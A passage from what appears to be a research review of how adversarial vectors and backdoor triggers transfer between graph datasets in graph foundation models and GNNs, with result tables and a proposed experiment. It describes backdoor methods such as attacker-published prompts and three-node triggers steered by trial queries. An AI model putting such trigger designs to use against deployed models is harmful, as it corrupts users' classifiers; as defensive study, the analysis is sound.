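| 1.34 | any | 0.56 | 0.02 |
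| 1.34 | shared only | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 2.68 | any | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 2.68 | shared only | 0.51 | 0.22 |

At the larger budget, the unrestricted vector did no better on PubMed than a random one. Restricting it to shared directions weakened it on Cora but made it more than three times as effective on PubMed. Kumar and Mishra attribute this to about half of the unrestricted vector's budget going into directions specific to Cora. The table is consistent with their explanation, since a shared-only vector with half the budget lowered accuracy on PubMed by 0.08, close to the unrestricted vector's 0.06. The Citeseer results are not very informative because the model was only 27% accurate there before the attack.

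Transfer was weaker still between less similar datasets. In another test on the model ZeroG, a vector along the main direction of the text representation transferred from Cora to Citeseer but barely affected PubMed. On a graph from Reddit, vectors designed on Cora did no more damage than random ones.

An outsider couldn't make these changes directly, because they alter vectors inside the model. Kumar and Mishra instead edited the class descriptions, which are part of the model's input. This lowered accuracy on citation graphs but had no effect on two social graphs.

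### Backdoors across datasets

Triggers have transferred between datasets much better than these vectors. In *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*, Xue, Lai and colleagues (2025) attack GraphCLIP, a foundation model that represents nodes through their text. The attacker publishes a prompt, which is a small vector that users add to the node features. The trigger combines a slight rewording of the target's text with links to a few added nodes whose text comes from the attacker's dataset.

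They trained the prompt and the trigger generator on one dataset and used both on another. They also tested ordinary GNNs. All figures are percentages for the user's dataset.

| Attacker's dataset → user's dataset | Model | Accuracy, no backdoor | Accuracy, backdoor | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora → Citeseer | GraphCLIP | 64.6 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Cora → Citeseer | GCN | 63.2 | 57.2 | 73.4 |
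| Cora → Citeseer | GAT | 62.2 | 58.4 | 87.5 |
| Citeseer → Cora | GraphCLIP | 51.8 | 49.3 | 86.6 |
| Citeseer → Cora | GCN | 57.8 | 35.3 | 81.4 |
| Citeseer → Cora | GAT | 56.0 | 39.3 | 96.0 |
| Cresci-15 → Twibot-20 | GraphCLIP | 56.6 | 58.4 | 97.4 |
| Cresci-15 → Twibot-20 | GCN | 50.2 | 50.6 | 99.6 |

The GCN and GAT results show that a trigger can transfer between datasets without a foundation model. But on Cora, the backdoor reduced both models' ordinary accuracy so much that a user might notice. The last two rows, which concern detecting automated social media accounts, are weak evidence because a model that labelled every account as human would be about 50% accurate on a balanced dataset, and the attack would appear to succeed every time without any trigger.

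The two datasets in each test pair also had to have the same classes, so the attacker's chosen class existed in both. Each pair came from one domain, either academic papers or social accounts.

GFM-BA, the attack in *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025), doesn't require the attacker to know the user's classes. It picks widely separated points in a pretrained model's representation, then trains a generator to produce a three-node trigger that moves a given node close to a chosen point. On the new dataset, the attacker makes a few trial queries to find which point leads to the desired class.

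In each test, GFM-BA's generator was trained on four datasets and tested on a fifth. Across five held-out datasets and three foundation models, the attack produced the chosen class for 79% to 100% of targets. An earlier attack, CrossBA, also moved most nodes with triggers into a single class, but the attacker couldn't choose which one. Attacks could therefore already transfer between datasets to some extent, and GFM-BA's main advance was letting the attacker choose the class.

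GFM-BA leaves the pretrained model's weights unchanged and exploits weaknesses that are already there, so by the usual definitions it is closer to evasion than to a backdoor, which is what Luo and colleagues call it. In Xue and colleagues' attack, the attacker controls the tuning of the prompt and distributes the result. As Liu and Li point out, most research on backdoors across domains lets the attacker tamper with the model, so it provides little evidence about an outsider who can change only the training data.

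### Overfitting or no common weakness

An attack may fail to transfer between datasets for two main reasons. It may have overfitted its source graph and missed a weakness that both datasets share, or the datasets may have no weakness in common.

Kumar and Mishra's results favour overfitting as the explanation for why the vectors they tested failed on a different dataset. Allowing more directions made the attack stronger on Cora and weaker on PubMed, the usual sign of overfitting. GFM-BA also shows that a generator trained on several datasets can find triggers that work on a new one. But even the vector restricted to fewer directions reduced accuracy on PubMed by only about a fifth, so overfitting may explain only part of the failure.

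The argument that graphs really differ is stronger for attacks that edit links. Under Zhu and colleagues' conditions, the same kind of link harms a target in one graph and protects it in another, so a fixed rule could not work on both, however long it was trained. A policy that accounted for homophily and the number of links might work on both.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by testing policies for choosing edits, with the same victim architecture and budget throughout.

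1. Train one policy on a single source graph and another on several source graphs together.
2. Train a separate policy on each source graph and each held-out graph, to show how much damage is possible there.
3. Apply the policies, retrain the victim on each edited graph, and compare the damage with that from random edits and from retraining alone.

If the joint policy, trained on several graphs, works on the held-out ones and the single-source policy doesn't, overfitting is the better explanation. If the joint policy fails even on its source graphs, while separate policies succeed on them, the graphs probably lack a common weakness that this kind of policy can exploit. If the joint policy works on its source graphs but not on the held-out ones, the result is ambiguous and the test needs more source graphs. Some of the graphs should be artificial so that researchers can vary homophily and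 density separately.
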